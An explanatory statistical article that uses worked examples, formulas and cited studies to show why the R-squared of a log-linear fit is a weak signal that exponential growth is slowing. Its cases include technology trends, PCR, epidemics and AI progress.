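# R-squared as a sign that exponential growth is slowing, and its limits

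## What do a log-linear fit and its R-squared measure?

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so a quantity that grows exponentially takes as long to double from 10 to 20 as from 10,000 to 20,000. Many measures of technical performance have grown roughly exponentially for decades. The best known is the number of transistors on a chip, whose steady doubling is called Moore's law. To check whether another measure grows exponentially, forecasters usually plot its logarithm against time, fit a straight line and report R-squared, the share of the variation in the logarithm that the line accounts for. R-squared is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line fits no better than a flat one.

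How strongly a high R-squared suggests that growth will continue, or a falling one that it is stalling, depends on how R-squared is calculated. Suppose a measure stood at 10 six years ago, has roughly doubled every year since, and now stands at 640. The straight line through the logarithms has an R-squared of 0.992, which looks like good evidence that the growth will continue for the next six years.

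### Slope and doubling time

The standard equation, which Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, apply to 28 technologies, is

$$q = q_0\,e^{bx}$$

where $q$ is performance, $q_0$ is performance at the start, $x$ is the number of years since then and $b$ is a constant. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $\ln q = \ln q_0 + bx$, which is a straight line with slope $b$. Equal percentage steps in the quantity have become equal vertical steps on the log scale.

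The doubling time is the time $e^{bx}$ takes to reach 2, which is $\ln 2 / b$, or about $0.693/b$. A slope of 0.693 per year means a doubling every year, and a slope of 0.1 means a doubling about every seven years.

A slowdown here means a lasting fall in the slope, and a stall is a slowdown that takes the slope to zero. By this definition, growth can slow even while the yearly gains get larger. If the measure above went from 640 to 960 next year, it would gain 320, more than the 290 it gained the year before, and its line on an ordinary chart would get steeper. But its growth would have dropped from roughly 100% a year to 50%, which would be a serious slowdown if it lasted.

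### Fitting the line to seven points

Here are the invented figures behind the example. The third column holds the natural logarithm of the measure, and the fourth holds the height of the fitted line in that year. (The rounding comes last, so some differences are off by 0.001.)

| Year | Measure | Logarithm | Fitted line | Residual | Residual squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.277 | +0.026 | 0.001 |
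| 1 | 17 | 2.833 | 2.977 | −0.143 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 45 | 3.807 | 3.676 | +0.131 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 90 | 4.500 | 4.376 | +0.124 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 130 | 4.868 | 5.075 | −0.208 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 350 | 5.858 | 5.775 | +0.083 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 640 | 6.461 | 6.474 | −0.013 | 0.000 |

A residual is the gap between an observation and the line. On a log scale it is close to a percentage error, so the residual of −0.208 in year 4 means that the measure was about 19% below the line. The fitted line is the least-squares line, which is the straight line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, here 0.104. Its slope is 0.700 per year, so the doubling time is 0.693/0.700, or 0.99 years.

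R-squared compares this 0.104 with a second sum, the total variation, which measures how far the logarithms lie from their own average of 4.376. Squaring those seven distances and adding them up gives 13.81. So

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.104}{13.81} = 0.992.$$

Nearly all of the 13.81 comes from the overall rise. The measure rose 64-fold, so the early points lie far below the average and the late ones far above it, and any line that rises at about the right rate will account for most of that variation. R-squared compares the fitted line with a horizontal one, which represents no growth. A value of 0.992 therefore shows that a rising line fits far better than a horizontal one, which was already clear from the figures.

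The slope has its own margin of error. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits least-squares lines to the logarithms of several AI metrics, then converts both ends of each slope's 95% confidence interval to doubling times. Doing the same for the seven points gives a doubling time between 10.8 and 13.2 months.

### Two formulas for R-squared

What would R-squared be if growth really were exponential, with some random noise on top? Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 10*, a set of notes on regression, derives the value that R-squared approaches as the number of points grows. It is the variance that the line produces, divided by that variance plus the variance of the noise:

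$$R^2 \to \frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + s^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the observations are evenly spaced over $T$ years, the variance of $x$ is close to $T^2/12$. Substituting that and dividing through gives

$$R^2 \approx \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{12\,s^2}{b^2T^2}}.$$

The product $bT$ is the total growth over the period, in log units. R-squared therefore depends only on the size of the scatter relative to that growth. The derivation assumes that the noise in each observation is independent of the noise in the one before, but in real series it often isn't.

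For the seven points the formula gives 0.986, a little under the true 0.992, because seven yearly observations are more spread out than $T^2/12$ implies and a line fitted to so few points partly fits their noise. With a hundred points the approximation is good. University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* simulates 100 points around a true straight line of slope 1.2, with $x$ from 1 to 10 and noise whose standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 20 across runs. The formula gives an R-squared of about 0.97 for the smallest noise and 0.02 for the largest, and the simulated values also fall steeply, even though the straight line was the correct model in every run.

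The second formula holds exactly for any straight-line fit with an intercept. It relates R-squared to the slope's t-statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimated slope). $S$ is the sum of squared distances of the dates from their average, which is 28 in the table, and $E$ is the sum of squared residuals.

- The line accounts for $b^2S$ of the total variation and leaves $E$ over, so $R^2 = b^2S/(b^2S + E)$.
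- With $n$ points, the squared standard error of the slope is $E/(n-2)$ divided by $S$.
- Hence $t^2 = (n-2)\,b^2S/E$.
- Solving that for $b^2S/E$ and putting it into the first line gives

$$R^2 = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + n - 2}.$$

In the example, the slope is 0.700 and its standard error is 0.027, so $t$ is 25.7, $t^2$ is about 660, and $R^2$ is 660/665, which is again 0.992.

Anyone who knows the slope, its standard error and the number of points can calculate R-squared, so it adds no new information. The t-statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error, measures how far the slope is from zero. A forecaster worried about a slowdown wants to know whether the slope of the last few years is lower than the slope of the years before. A log-linear fit has only one slope for the whole period, so a change in slope can affect R-squared only indirectly, by making the residuals larger.

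R-squared also omits the number of points in the fit, which affects how precisely the slope is estimated. An R-squared of 0.92 from 35 points implies a t-statistic of 19.5 and a 95% confidence interval of about ±10% around the slope. With five points, the same R-squared implies a t-statistic of 5.9 and an interval of about ±54%.

### The survey by Magee and colleagues

People who trust a high R-squared can cite a large body of data. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) collected performance records for 28 "technological domains". A domain is a set of devices, such as batteries or wind turbines, that serve one function using one body of knowledge. Most of the measures are ratios, such as watts per dollar. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, report 71 separate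 metrics. In all 28 domains, the log-linear fit of performance against time had an R-squared above 0.7.

Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, later published one metric for each domain, adding magnetic materials and hybrid corn to the original 28. R-squared runs from 0.73 for superconductivity to 0.99 for camera sensitivity and fuel cells, and 21 of the 30 values are 0.90 or higher. A few of them, with doubling times worked out from the published slopes:

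| Domain | Period | Points in the series | Slope per year | Doubling time (years) | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sensitivity | 1987–2008 | 11 | 0.156 | 4.4 | 0.99 |
| Passenger aircraft | 1926–1975 | 12 | 0.122 | 5.7 | 0.98 |
| Microprocessors | 1972–2006 | 12 | 0.363 | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| Solar panels | 1968–2009 | 35 | 0.095 | 7.3 | 0.94 |
| 3D printing | 1991–2006 | 5 | 0.376 | 1.8 | 0.92 |
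| CT scanners | 1971–2006 | 13 | 0.367 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| Superconductivity | 1970–1995 | 7 | 0.095 | 7.3 | 0.73 |

Microprocessors and CT scanners improved at almost the same pace, and so did solar panels and superconductors, but the R-squared values within each pair are far apart. The speed of progress therefore doesn't explain the difference between an R-squared of 0.97 and one of 0.78.

The fits use only record-breakers, meaning products that beat everything before them, and where a series was long enough they also leave out the years before 1976. Excluding the other products is reasonable for tracking the frontier, but it removes much of the downward scatter and so tends to raise R-squared. Some of the series are also very short. For 3D printing, five points and an R-squared of 0.92 give a 95% interval for the slope of about 0.17 to 0.58, or a doubling time between 14 months and four years.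 The interval is even wider if one of the five points was not a record.

Magee and colleagues are more careful than many who cite their survey. They write that even where R-squared exceeds 0.9, the exponential relationship "is not perfect", and they recommend treating it as a foundation for more complex, nearly exponential descriptions. The working-paper version, *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014), had already warned that R-squared was not enough by itself, and the researchers also screened their fits by confidence intervals. Magee and colleagues used R-squared mainly to compare explanations. Time predicted performance well in every domain, whereas the number of patents, a proxy for inventive effort, gave an R-squared below 0.5 in nine of them. They concluded that Moore's law, with time as the driver, describes long-run change across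 many designs better than "experience curves", which tie improvement to accumulated effort such as past production. This is a sensible use of R-squared, since both explanations are tested against the same performance data.

### Was exponential, is exponential, will stay exponential

A high R-squared often does duty for several claims at once, and they need different evidence.

The most modest reading of a high R-squared is that growth was exponential over the period in the data. Triulzi and Magee present R-squared as a measure of the goodness of fit of "the exponential hypothesis". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that it chose an exponential for its own trend partly because R-squared was at least 0.96. Carnegie Mellon University's notes contradict this reading, stating that R-squared "does not measure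 goodness of fit" because it can be close to 1 when the model is wrong and close to 0 when the model is right. That is the better view, although a very low R-squared on a measure that has risen a thousandfold would still be a reason to look for another curve.

Electric motors are an example of how much the distinction can matter. Woo and Magee estimated the yearly improvement in power per kilogram from 1881 to a series of later end dates. The rate was 5.5% for data up to 1929, 5.0% up to 1940, 3.9% up to 1964, 3.1% up to 1979 and 2.9% up to 1993. The estimate fell each time they added later years because growth in those years was slower than before. Yet the line fitted to the whole record has an R-squared of 0.83, and Woo and Magee take the high values in their table to mean that a single rate describes the progress well. For CT scanners, the estimate fell from 181% a year (data to 1976)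 to 37% (data to 2006), with an R-squared of 0.78.

The estimates for other technologies fell less. Those for microprocessors were 38% to 1985, 32% to 1999 and 36% to 2006. A statistical test across 18 products showed no general tendency for improvement to slow as the products spread through their markets. The test is not very sensitive, though, because each "later" period includes all of the earlier one, which dilutes any change.

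The claim that growth is still exponential is about the newest observations, which are always a small part of the record. R-squared pools them with all the older ones. For passenger aircraft, the R-squared of 0.98 covers 1926 to 1975 and contains no information about aircraft built since.

The remaining claim, that growth will continue, is the one investors and planners need. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) relies on it when it treats improvement rates between 3.1% and 65% a year as "roughly time independent" and recommends them as a guide to business strategy. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) go further in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. They call constant exponential improvement the "Generalized Moore's Law" and use patent citations to estimate a yearly rate for 1,757 domains, most of which have no performance record.

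Singh and colleagues have an argument for constancy that does not depend on R-squared. Critics point to S-shaped curves, in which performance rises quickly and then flattens. Singh and colleagues reply that the flattening usually belongs to one firm or one generation of a product, and that the domain as a whole keeps improving when a new design takes over. They cite work on disk-drive components and on optical lithography (the printing of circuits with light), where an apparent limit did not last. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns what happened to technologies after people expected them to level off. How strongly it supports constancy depends on how many technologies did level off, and a survey of log-linear fits is a poor way to find them, since the electric motor passed with an R-squared of 0.83.

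## How much does a slowdown lower R-squared?

The electric motor's R-squared of 0.83 is among the lower values in the survey, and its slowdown may well have contributed to that. In theory, a slowdown should lower R-squared because it enlarges the residuals of a fit to the full record, and in a fit to only the last few years it also flattens the line, leaving less growth relative to the same scatter. The practical question is whether R-squared falls far enough, and soon enough, to be noticeable.

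### People who already use the signal

Stock traders use the short-window version. StockCharts' *Linear Regression R2* describes an indicator that fits a line to the latest 14 prices and plots its R-squared as the window moves. In one example, shares in the fund manager BlackRock fell in September and then flattened out. R-squared was near 1 for several days of the fall and dropped to nearly zero soon after the price went flat. R-squared is well suited to traders using this chart, who want to know whether there is any trend at all. Forecasters usually have a harder problem, because most slowdowns leave some growth.

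Microbiologists use the full-record version. Bacteria in a fresh culture multiply exponentially until their food runs out, so a biologist who wants the growth rate has to find where exponential growth ended. Hemmerich, Wiechert and Oldiges (2017), in *Automated growth rate determination in high-throughput microbioreactor systems*, present a program that fits a line to the logarithms, then deletes the last reading and refits until adjusted R-squared (which includes a small correction for the number of points) exceeds 0.99. They add that this test alone is "not sufficient". With a reading every nine minutes, the fit could pass 0.99 while still including several readings from the flat part. The program therefore also requires that the latest increase be larger than the one before and that neither be negative.

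An informal example comes from the start of the pandemic, when Brian Whatcott was tracking Covid-19 cases in Oklahoma. In an email quoted by Cleyet (2020) in *six more days in Okla*, he wrote that when the R-squared of his exponential fit fell below 0.95, a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling) began to show a much lower ceiling. This took several days of slower growth, and he suspected the dip was only "a pot-hole". Three slow days had already cut his projected total from millions of cases to about a thousand.

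### A stall at the end of a record

The simplest model of a slowdown is a broken trend: two straight lines on a log scale that meet at the date where the slope changes. In the first case, growth stops completely and the data have no noise, so only the bend can lower R-squared.

Let time $x$ run from 0 to 1 over the record, and choose units in which the logarithm $y$ rises with a slope of 1 until time $c$. After that it stays at $c$. For a straight-line fit, R-squared is the squared correlation between $x$ and $y$, as Carnegie Mellon University's notes show:

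$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

With many evenly spaced points, each of these comes from a short integral.

- The average of $x$ is $1/2$, and its variance is $1/12$.
- The average of $y$ is $c - c^2/2$ and the average of $y^2$ is $c^2 - 2c^3/3$, so the variance of $y$ is $c^3(4-3c)/12$.
- The average of $xy$ is $c/2 - c^3/6$, so the covariance is $c^2(3-2c)/12$.

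Substituting them gives

$$R^2 = \frac{c\,(3-2c)^2}{4-3c}.$$

The formula is easier to read in terms of the flat share of the record, $f = 1 - c$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{4f^3}{1+3f}.$$

The loss in R-squared grows roughly with the cube of $f$ while $f$ is small. R-squared is therefore a poor early warning, because a stall that has lasted for a tenth of the record lowers it by only 0.003.

The same steps work when growth drops to a fraction $r$ of its old rate instead of stopping. With $A = c^2(3-2c)$ and $B = c^3(4-3c)$, the result is

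$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{4(1-r)^2c^3f^3}{r^2 + 2r(1-r)A + (1-r)^2B}.$$

| Share of the record after the break | R-squared if growth stops | R-squared if growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| 20% | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| 30% | 0.943 | 0.988 |
| 40% | 0.884 | 0.980 |
| 50% | 0.800 | 0.973 |

The last column hardly moves. In fact a single halving of the growth rate, at whatever date it comes, can never take the R-squared of noise-free data below 0.97. On a log scale, Whatcott's threshold of 0.95 would miss every such halving, and it would catch a complete stall only once the flat stretch made up more than a quarter of the record. (He fitted the case totals themselves, which gives the latest days more weight.)

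The formula also explains the trouble Hemmerich and colleagues had. R-squared stays above 0.99 until the flat share reaches about 15%. One of their cultures grew exponentially for about nine hours, so in a noise-free, unweighted fit, roughly an hour and a half of flat readings could follow before R-squared fell below 0.99. That is about eleven readings at nine-minute intervals.

A small drop in R-squared also doesn't indicate whether growth has slowed or sped up. Reversing the order of the data leaves R-squared unchanged, so a growth rate that doubles halfway through a record gives the same 0.973 as one that halves. The University of Toronto's *The Coefficient of Determination* includes an example of data that bend upward. A straight line fitted to the atmospheric concentration of CFCs from 1977 to 1990 has an R-squared of 0.996, although the points lie above the line at first, then below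 it, then above it again.

### Eight years of doubling, then two flat years

In this example, a measure doubles every year for eight years and then doesn't grow for two. The table gives its size in doublings, so 8 means $2^8$, or 256 times the starting value.

| Year | Doublings so far | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.11 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.85 | +0.15 |
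| 6 | 6 | 5.60 | +0.40 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.35 | +0.65 |
| 9 | 8 | 8.22 | −0.22 |
| 10 | 8 | 9.09 | −1.09 |

The line here is the fit to all eleven yearly points, and its R-squared is 0.97. By most people's standards that is an excellent fit. But the last point is 1.09 doublings below the line, so the measure is less than half of what the line implies. It is also four times below the old trend, which would have reached ten doublings by now. (With monthly readings, R-squared is 0.98 and the last point is about 2.4 times below the line.)

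The fitted slope is 0.87 doublings a year, but the measure never grew at that rate. It grew faster for eight years and then stopped growing. Extending the line for two more years would give a forecast of 10.8 doublings in total, which would make the measure about seven times its present value.

R-squared fell from exactly 1 in year 8 to 0.991 in year 9 and 0.972 in year 10. Without noise, even the first drop would be conclusive, because only a bend could cause it. But suppose each observation has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logs, so that a typical point is off by a factor of about 1.6. R-squared then falls by only about 0.02, from about 0.94 after the eight good years to about 0.92 after the two flat ones. If growth had continued, it would have risen to about 0.96, because the same scatter is smaller relative to a longer rise. The drop of 0.02 is small compared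 with the variation due to chance, since with nine points and perfectly steady growth, R-squared is between about 0.88 and 0.98 in nine records out of ten.

A longer history makes the stall even harder to see in R-squared. In the next table, the quantity doubles every year and then stalls for two years, and only the length of the record varies. The values come from the noise-free formula for closely spaced data. In that formula, the gap between the last point and the fitted line, in log units, is $c^2$ times the gap between the last point and the old trend.

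| Length of record | R-squared | Last point's distance below the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.884 | 1.6 times |
| 10 years | 0.980 | 2.4 times |
| 20 years | 0.997 | 3.1 times |
| 40 years | 0.9996 | 3.5 times |

In every row, the measure is a quarter of the value its old trend predicts. As the record gets longer, R-squared moves closer to 1 even though the last residual gets larger. With forty years of data, the stall is clear in the residuals but barely lowers R-squared.

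### Slowdowns without a sharp break

Growth often fades gradually, and a gradual slowdown is harder still to detect this way. If the growth rate falls steadily through the whole record, by a total of $d$ times its average, then for noise-free data

$$R^2 = \frac{60}{60+d^2}.$$

If the growth rate falls steadily to half its starting value, it goes from 4/3 of its average to 2/3 of it, so $d$ is 2/3 and R-squared is 0.993. If the rate falls to zero by the last day of the record, $d$ is 2 and R-squared is still 0.94.

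A high R-squared can hide a slowdown even from professionals who measure growth, as the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) shows. PCR copies DNA in cycles, at best doubling the amount each time (100% efficiency), and slows down as copies build up. Laboratories can estimate efficiency from the slope of the log-linear part of the curve. In *Critical evaluation of methods used to determine amplification efficiency refutes the exponential*, Rutledge and Stewart (2008) fitted lines to six cycles in each of five curves and got an average R-squared of 0.9991. According to their S-shaped model of the reaction, efficiency fell by 15–30% within those six cycles.

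A model predicted that fall, and critics could question the model, but a separate check supports it. The slopes of the straight stretches implied an average efficiency of 80.3%, while a test on a series of diluted samples, which many laboratories treat as the gold standard, gave 92.0% to 92.6%. The two methods should have agreed if growth had been exponential within the six cycles. The size of the effect is also about right, since a steady fall of a quarter in the growth rate lowers R-squared by only about 0.001.

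Choosing the stretch by its R-squared doesn't solve this. In *Model based analysis of real-time PCR data from DNA binding dye protocols*, the researchers used LinRegPCR, a program that by default selects the four to six points with the highest R-squared. They then inspected every curve and moved the stretch by hand where they thought it necessary.

### Fitting only the last few years

The obvious remedy for dilution is to drop the old data by using a moving window. The forecaster fits a line to, say, the last five years and refits it as new observations arrive. Once the window holds only data from after the slowdown, the trend no longer bends, but R-squared still falls because the fitted line is flatter.

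The earlier formula for a noisy exponential gives the size of the fall. With yearly doubling, $b$ is 0.693. Over a five-year window, the line's variance is $b^2T^2/12$, or 1.00. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logs, its variance is 0.25, so R-squared is 1.00/1.25, or 0.80. If the growth rate halves, the line's variance drops to 0.25 and R-squared is 0.25/0.50, or 0.50. If the growth rate falls to a quarter of its original value, R-squared is 0.20.

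These changes are large, and R-squared does signal the slowdown here. But it falls because the slope fell, and the regression output also reports the slope. R-squared is also more ambiguous than the slope. If growth stayed at a doubling a year and the noise doubled, R-squared would also fall to 0.50, but the expected slope would not change.

R-squared takes five years to fall by the full amount. Until then, the window includes data from both before and after the break, and the formula for the broken trend, with the noise added back, gives R-squared. The slopes are in doublings per year.

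| Years since the change | R-squared, growth stops | Slope, growth stops | R-squared, growth halves | Slope, growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

R-squared falls from 0.80 to 0.75 after a year of no growth, and from 0.80 to 0.72 two years after the growth rate halves. Acting on a drop of this size would require knowing how much R-squared varies by chance.

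### How much R-squared varies by chance

R-squared varies a lot by chance when the window holds few points. In a complete stall, the true slope is zero. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that in this case, if the noise is normal and independent, the R-squared of a line through $n$ points follows a beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-2)/2$. Its average is $1/(n-1)$, so a stalled series with ten points has an average R-squared of 0.11, and one such series in twenty will score above 0.40 by chance. With twenty points, that cut-off is 0.20. Marinov's *R-Squared Method in Forex Trading* gives the same cut-offs for windows of 10 and 20 periods, and 0.77 for a window of five.

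When some growth remains, the calculation needs a noncentral F distribution. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (2019) uses this distribution to calculate the range of R-squared values a sample may have, given the true R-squared. The distribution has an extra parameter that measures how easily the slope can be detected in the data. *Accurate confidence interval estimation for non-centrality parameters and effect size indices* (2021) derives this parameter as the number of points times the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. In the five-year window, that ratio is 4 with yearly doubling, 1 if the slope halves and 1/4 if the slope falls to a quarter. The table gives the range containing the middle 90% of R-squared values when the whole window falls after the change.

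| Growth in the window | R-squared with very many points | Range with 10 points | Range with 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 0.80 | 0.68–0.94 | 0.71–0.90 |
| Half that rate | 0.50 | 0.21–0.83 | 0.29–0.74 |
| A quarter of that rate | 0.20 | 0.01–0.66 | 0.02–0.51 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00–0.40 | 0.00–0.20 |

With ten data points, an R-squared of 0.75 would be unremarkable whether growth had not slowed or had halved five years ago. StockCharts similarly warns traders that a value around 0.5 may mean that a trend is starting, that a trend is weakening, or that prices are just choppy. More frequent observations help, provided that their errors are independent.

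A longer window also separates the cases better. With a ten-year window and twenty points, healthy growth gives an R-squared between 0.91 and 0.97, and growth at half that rate gives one between 0.71 and 0.90, so the two ranges no longer overlap. But this holds only when the slowdown has lasted all ten years. Two years after growth halves, the expected R-squared in the ten-year window has fallen only from 0.94 to 0.93, a smaller change than in the five-year window. Shortening the window can lower R-squared even without a slowdown. In a University of Virginia Library simulation, 100 points with $x$ between 1 and 10 had an R-squared of 0.94, but the same number of points with $x$ between 1 and 2 had an R-squared of 0.15. The slope, the noise and the average squared residual were the same in both runs. A forecaster who shortens the window to focus on more recent data should therefore expect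 a low R-squared even when growth has not slowed.

The slope detects a slowdown more reliably than R-squared does on the same data. Suppose a forecaster sets each alarm to go off by mistake in 5% of windows when growth hasn't slowed, and the growth rate then halves for the full five years. With ten points, an alarm based on R-squared misses the halving about 30% of the time. An alarm that compares the window's slope with the old growth rate misses it about 11% of the time, if the forecaster knows the old rate well. With twenty points, the R-squared alarm misses it about 8% of the time and the slope alarm less than 1%. R-squared does worse because it also depends on how much scatter the window happens to contain, which is hard to estimate from a few points.

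Biologists who need growth rates differ on how to use R-squared and the slope. *A bifidobacterial enzyme orchestrates ecology and function of infant gut bacterial community* fitted a line to every 12-hour window of a 72-hour culture and took the one with the highest R-squared as the exponential phase. Tuo, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Metabolic dependency profiling guides staggered antibiotic administration to enhance killing of antibiotic-tolerant*, instead discarded every four-point window with an R-squared below 0.95 and chose the steepest slope among the rest. The second method is better for a forecaster because it uses R-squared to reject windows that are too noisy and the slope to measure the growth rate.

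## Can a near-perfect exponential fit rule out a slowdown soon?

A near-perfect exponential fit can't rule out a slowdown soon. Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Far below the curve's ceiling, logistic and exponential growth are practically the same, so a straight line through the logarithms of the data fits both almost perfectly.

### A logistic curve on a log scale

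The equation of the logistic curve is

$$y = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the growth rate at the start and $t_0$ is the date of the inflection point, when the measure reaches half its ceiling. Differentiating and dividing by $y$ gives the proportional growth rate, which is the slope on a log scale:

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right).$$

The growth rate is therefore the starting rate times the fraction of the ceiling that remains. A measure at 10% of its ceiling grows at 90% of its starting rate, and at the inflection point it grows at half its starting rate. The yearly gain, $ky(1-y/L)$, is largest at that point, so progress on an ordinary chart looks fastest when the growth rate has already halved.

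The next table gives the R-squared of a log-linear fit to a noise-free logistic curve. The readings are closely spaced and begin when the measure is at 0.1% of its ceiling. The last two columns are percentages of the starting growth rate.

| Share of ceiling at the last reading | R-squared | Slope of the fitted line | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9999 | 98% | 90% |
| 25% | 0.9994 | 96% | 75% |
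| 50% | 0.997 | 93% | 50% |
| 75% | 0.990 | 87% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.975 | 80% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.915 | 63% | 1% |

At the inflection point R-squared is 0.997, and it is still 0.975 when nine tenths of the growth rate has gone.

If the measure starts at 0.1% of the ceiling and initially doubles every year, it reaches the inflection point in almost exactly ten years. It stays within 12% of the fitted line for the first nine years, then falls to 28% below it by the inflection point. Extending the line for three more years gives a forecast of 4.8 times the ceiling, when the measure will be at 89% of the ceiling.

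Noise makes the two cases even harder to tell apart. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logs, as in the earlier examples, the ten-year record has an R-squared of about 0.93, while a true exponential with the same length and noise would have about 0.94.

### Fitting the logistic curve instead

A forecaster who expects a ceiling could fit a logistic curve and estimate $L$ directly. The mathematician John Cook tried this under ideal conditions in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, and it worked only once the curve was visibly levelling off. He generated 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point at time 0, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software found no answer with data from time −5 to −2 or with data up to the inflection point. With data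 up to time 2, when the curve has reached 88% of its ceiling, the estimates over repeated runs ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With data up to time 3 (95% of the ceiling), they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

Cook's test is harsher than it needs to be because it uses noise of the same size everywhere. At time −5 the curve is at only 0.007, far below the noise of 0.05. Errors in technological data are more often proportional to the measure, which makes the early points more informative. For eleven yearly readings that end at the inflection point, with independent errors of about 10%, a standard approximation gives a quite useful 95% interval for the ceiling, from roughly 0.6 to 1.6 times its true value. With errors of 0.5 in natural logs, however, the interval runs from about a tenth of the true ceiling to eleven times it. In more than one such record in five, chance alone would make the points bend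 upward, and the data would seem to have no ceiling.

Stuart Armstrong makes the same point with a picture in *Distinguishing logistic curves*. He plots the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$ up to its inflection point against the exponential $0.51e^{0.69x}$, which never levels off. Some values from the two formulas:

| $x$ | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
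| −3 | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.128 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.256 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.510 |

The curves are never more than 0.02 apart, so on an ordinary chart a little noise would hide the difference. They are easier to tell apart on a log scale, because at $x=-5$ the exponential is 2.4 times as high as the logistic, which a forecaster with good early data could see. Armstrong's second pair is harder to tell apart on a log scale. He stops the logistic at a quarter of its ceiling and compares it with $0.64e^{0.85x}$, and the two differ by a factor of less than 1.4 even at $x=-5$.

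All of this assumes the curve is logistic, which early data can't confirm. In the logistic equation, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached, but growth could just as plausibly slow in other ways. Suppose careful measurements show that the growth rate has fallen by 10% from its starting value.

- If the loss equals the share of the ceiling reached, as in the logistic curve, the share is 10% and the ceiling is 10 times the present level.
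- If the loss equals the square of that share, the share is 32% and the ceiling is only about 3 times the present level.
- If the loss equals its square root, the share is 1% and the ceiling is 100 times the present level.

The damping might also begin only at some threshold, such as when a factory runs out of a raw material. The data before the threshold would then be perfectly exponential, so no amount of precision would reveal the limit.

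Knowledge from outside the data can supply the ceiling. An epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains, and physics limits how fast a given type of engine can go. Even a rough estimate helps, because doubling the ceiling delays the inflection point by only about one doubling time. For a measure that doubles every year, a tenfold error in the ceiling shifts the inflection point by a little over three years.

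### A slowdown need not be close

If early data can't show where the ceiling is, they can't show that it is near. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), a response to people who answer forecasts of rapid AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-shaped curves. Alexander agrees that they do, but objects that this doesn't tell us when growth will slow, and that people who make this argument tend to assume the slowdown will come about now.

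He gives three examples of forecasters who made that assumption. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Official forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar power growth would slow, but it didn't. An early 2026 analysis of AI capabilities projected that they would level off, but by his account the next model to come out contradicted this.

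These examples show that people can call the end of a trend much too early, but not how often they do, because Alexander picked them for being wrong. A fair count would include forecasts of a slowdown that came true. His post also includes a trend that did stop, the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Each generation levelled off and a better one replaced it, as Singh and colleagues describe for technology in general, until nobody had enough reason to pay for the next.

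Alexander advises forecasters to understand the process that produces the trend, as an epidemiologist does with an infection rate and a susceptible population. He thinks this is only partly possible for AI, because forecasters know a fair amount about the cost and pace of building data centres but much less about why larger models perform better or whether that will last. He therefore argues that anyone who predicts the trend will stop short of some level should either produce a model of the process or explain why they reject the default for a process nobody understands.

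### Estimating from the age of a trend

Alexander's proposed default is Lindy's Law, the rule that a thing will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 it is seven years old and, by this rule, will probably last about seven more. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

That figure comes from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting to a given age falls as a power of that age. If the power is 1, a trend aged $a$ has a chance of $a/(a+m)$ of lasting at least $m$ more years. With $a=7$ and $m=2$ this is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance of the trend ending within two years is 22%. The same formula gives the trend a 41% chance of lasting another ten years, so the rule gives little assurance that exponential growth will continue for long.

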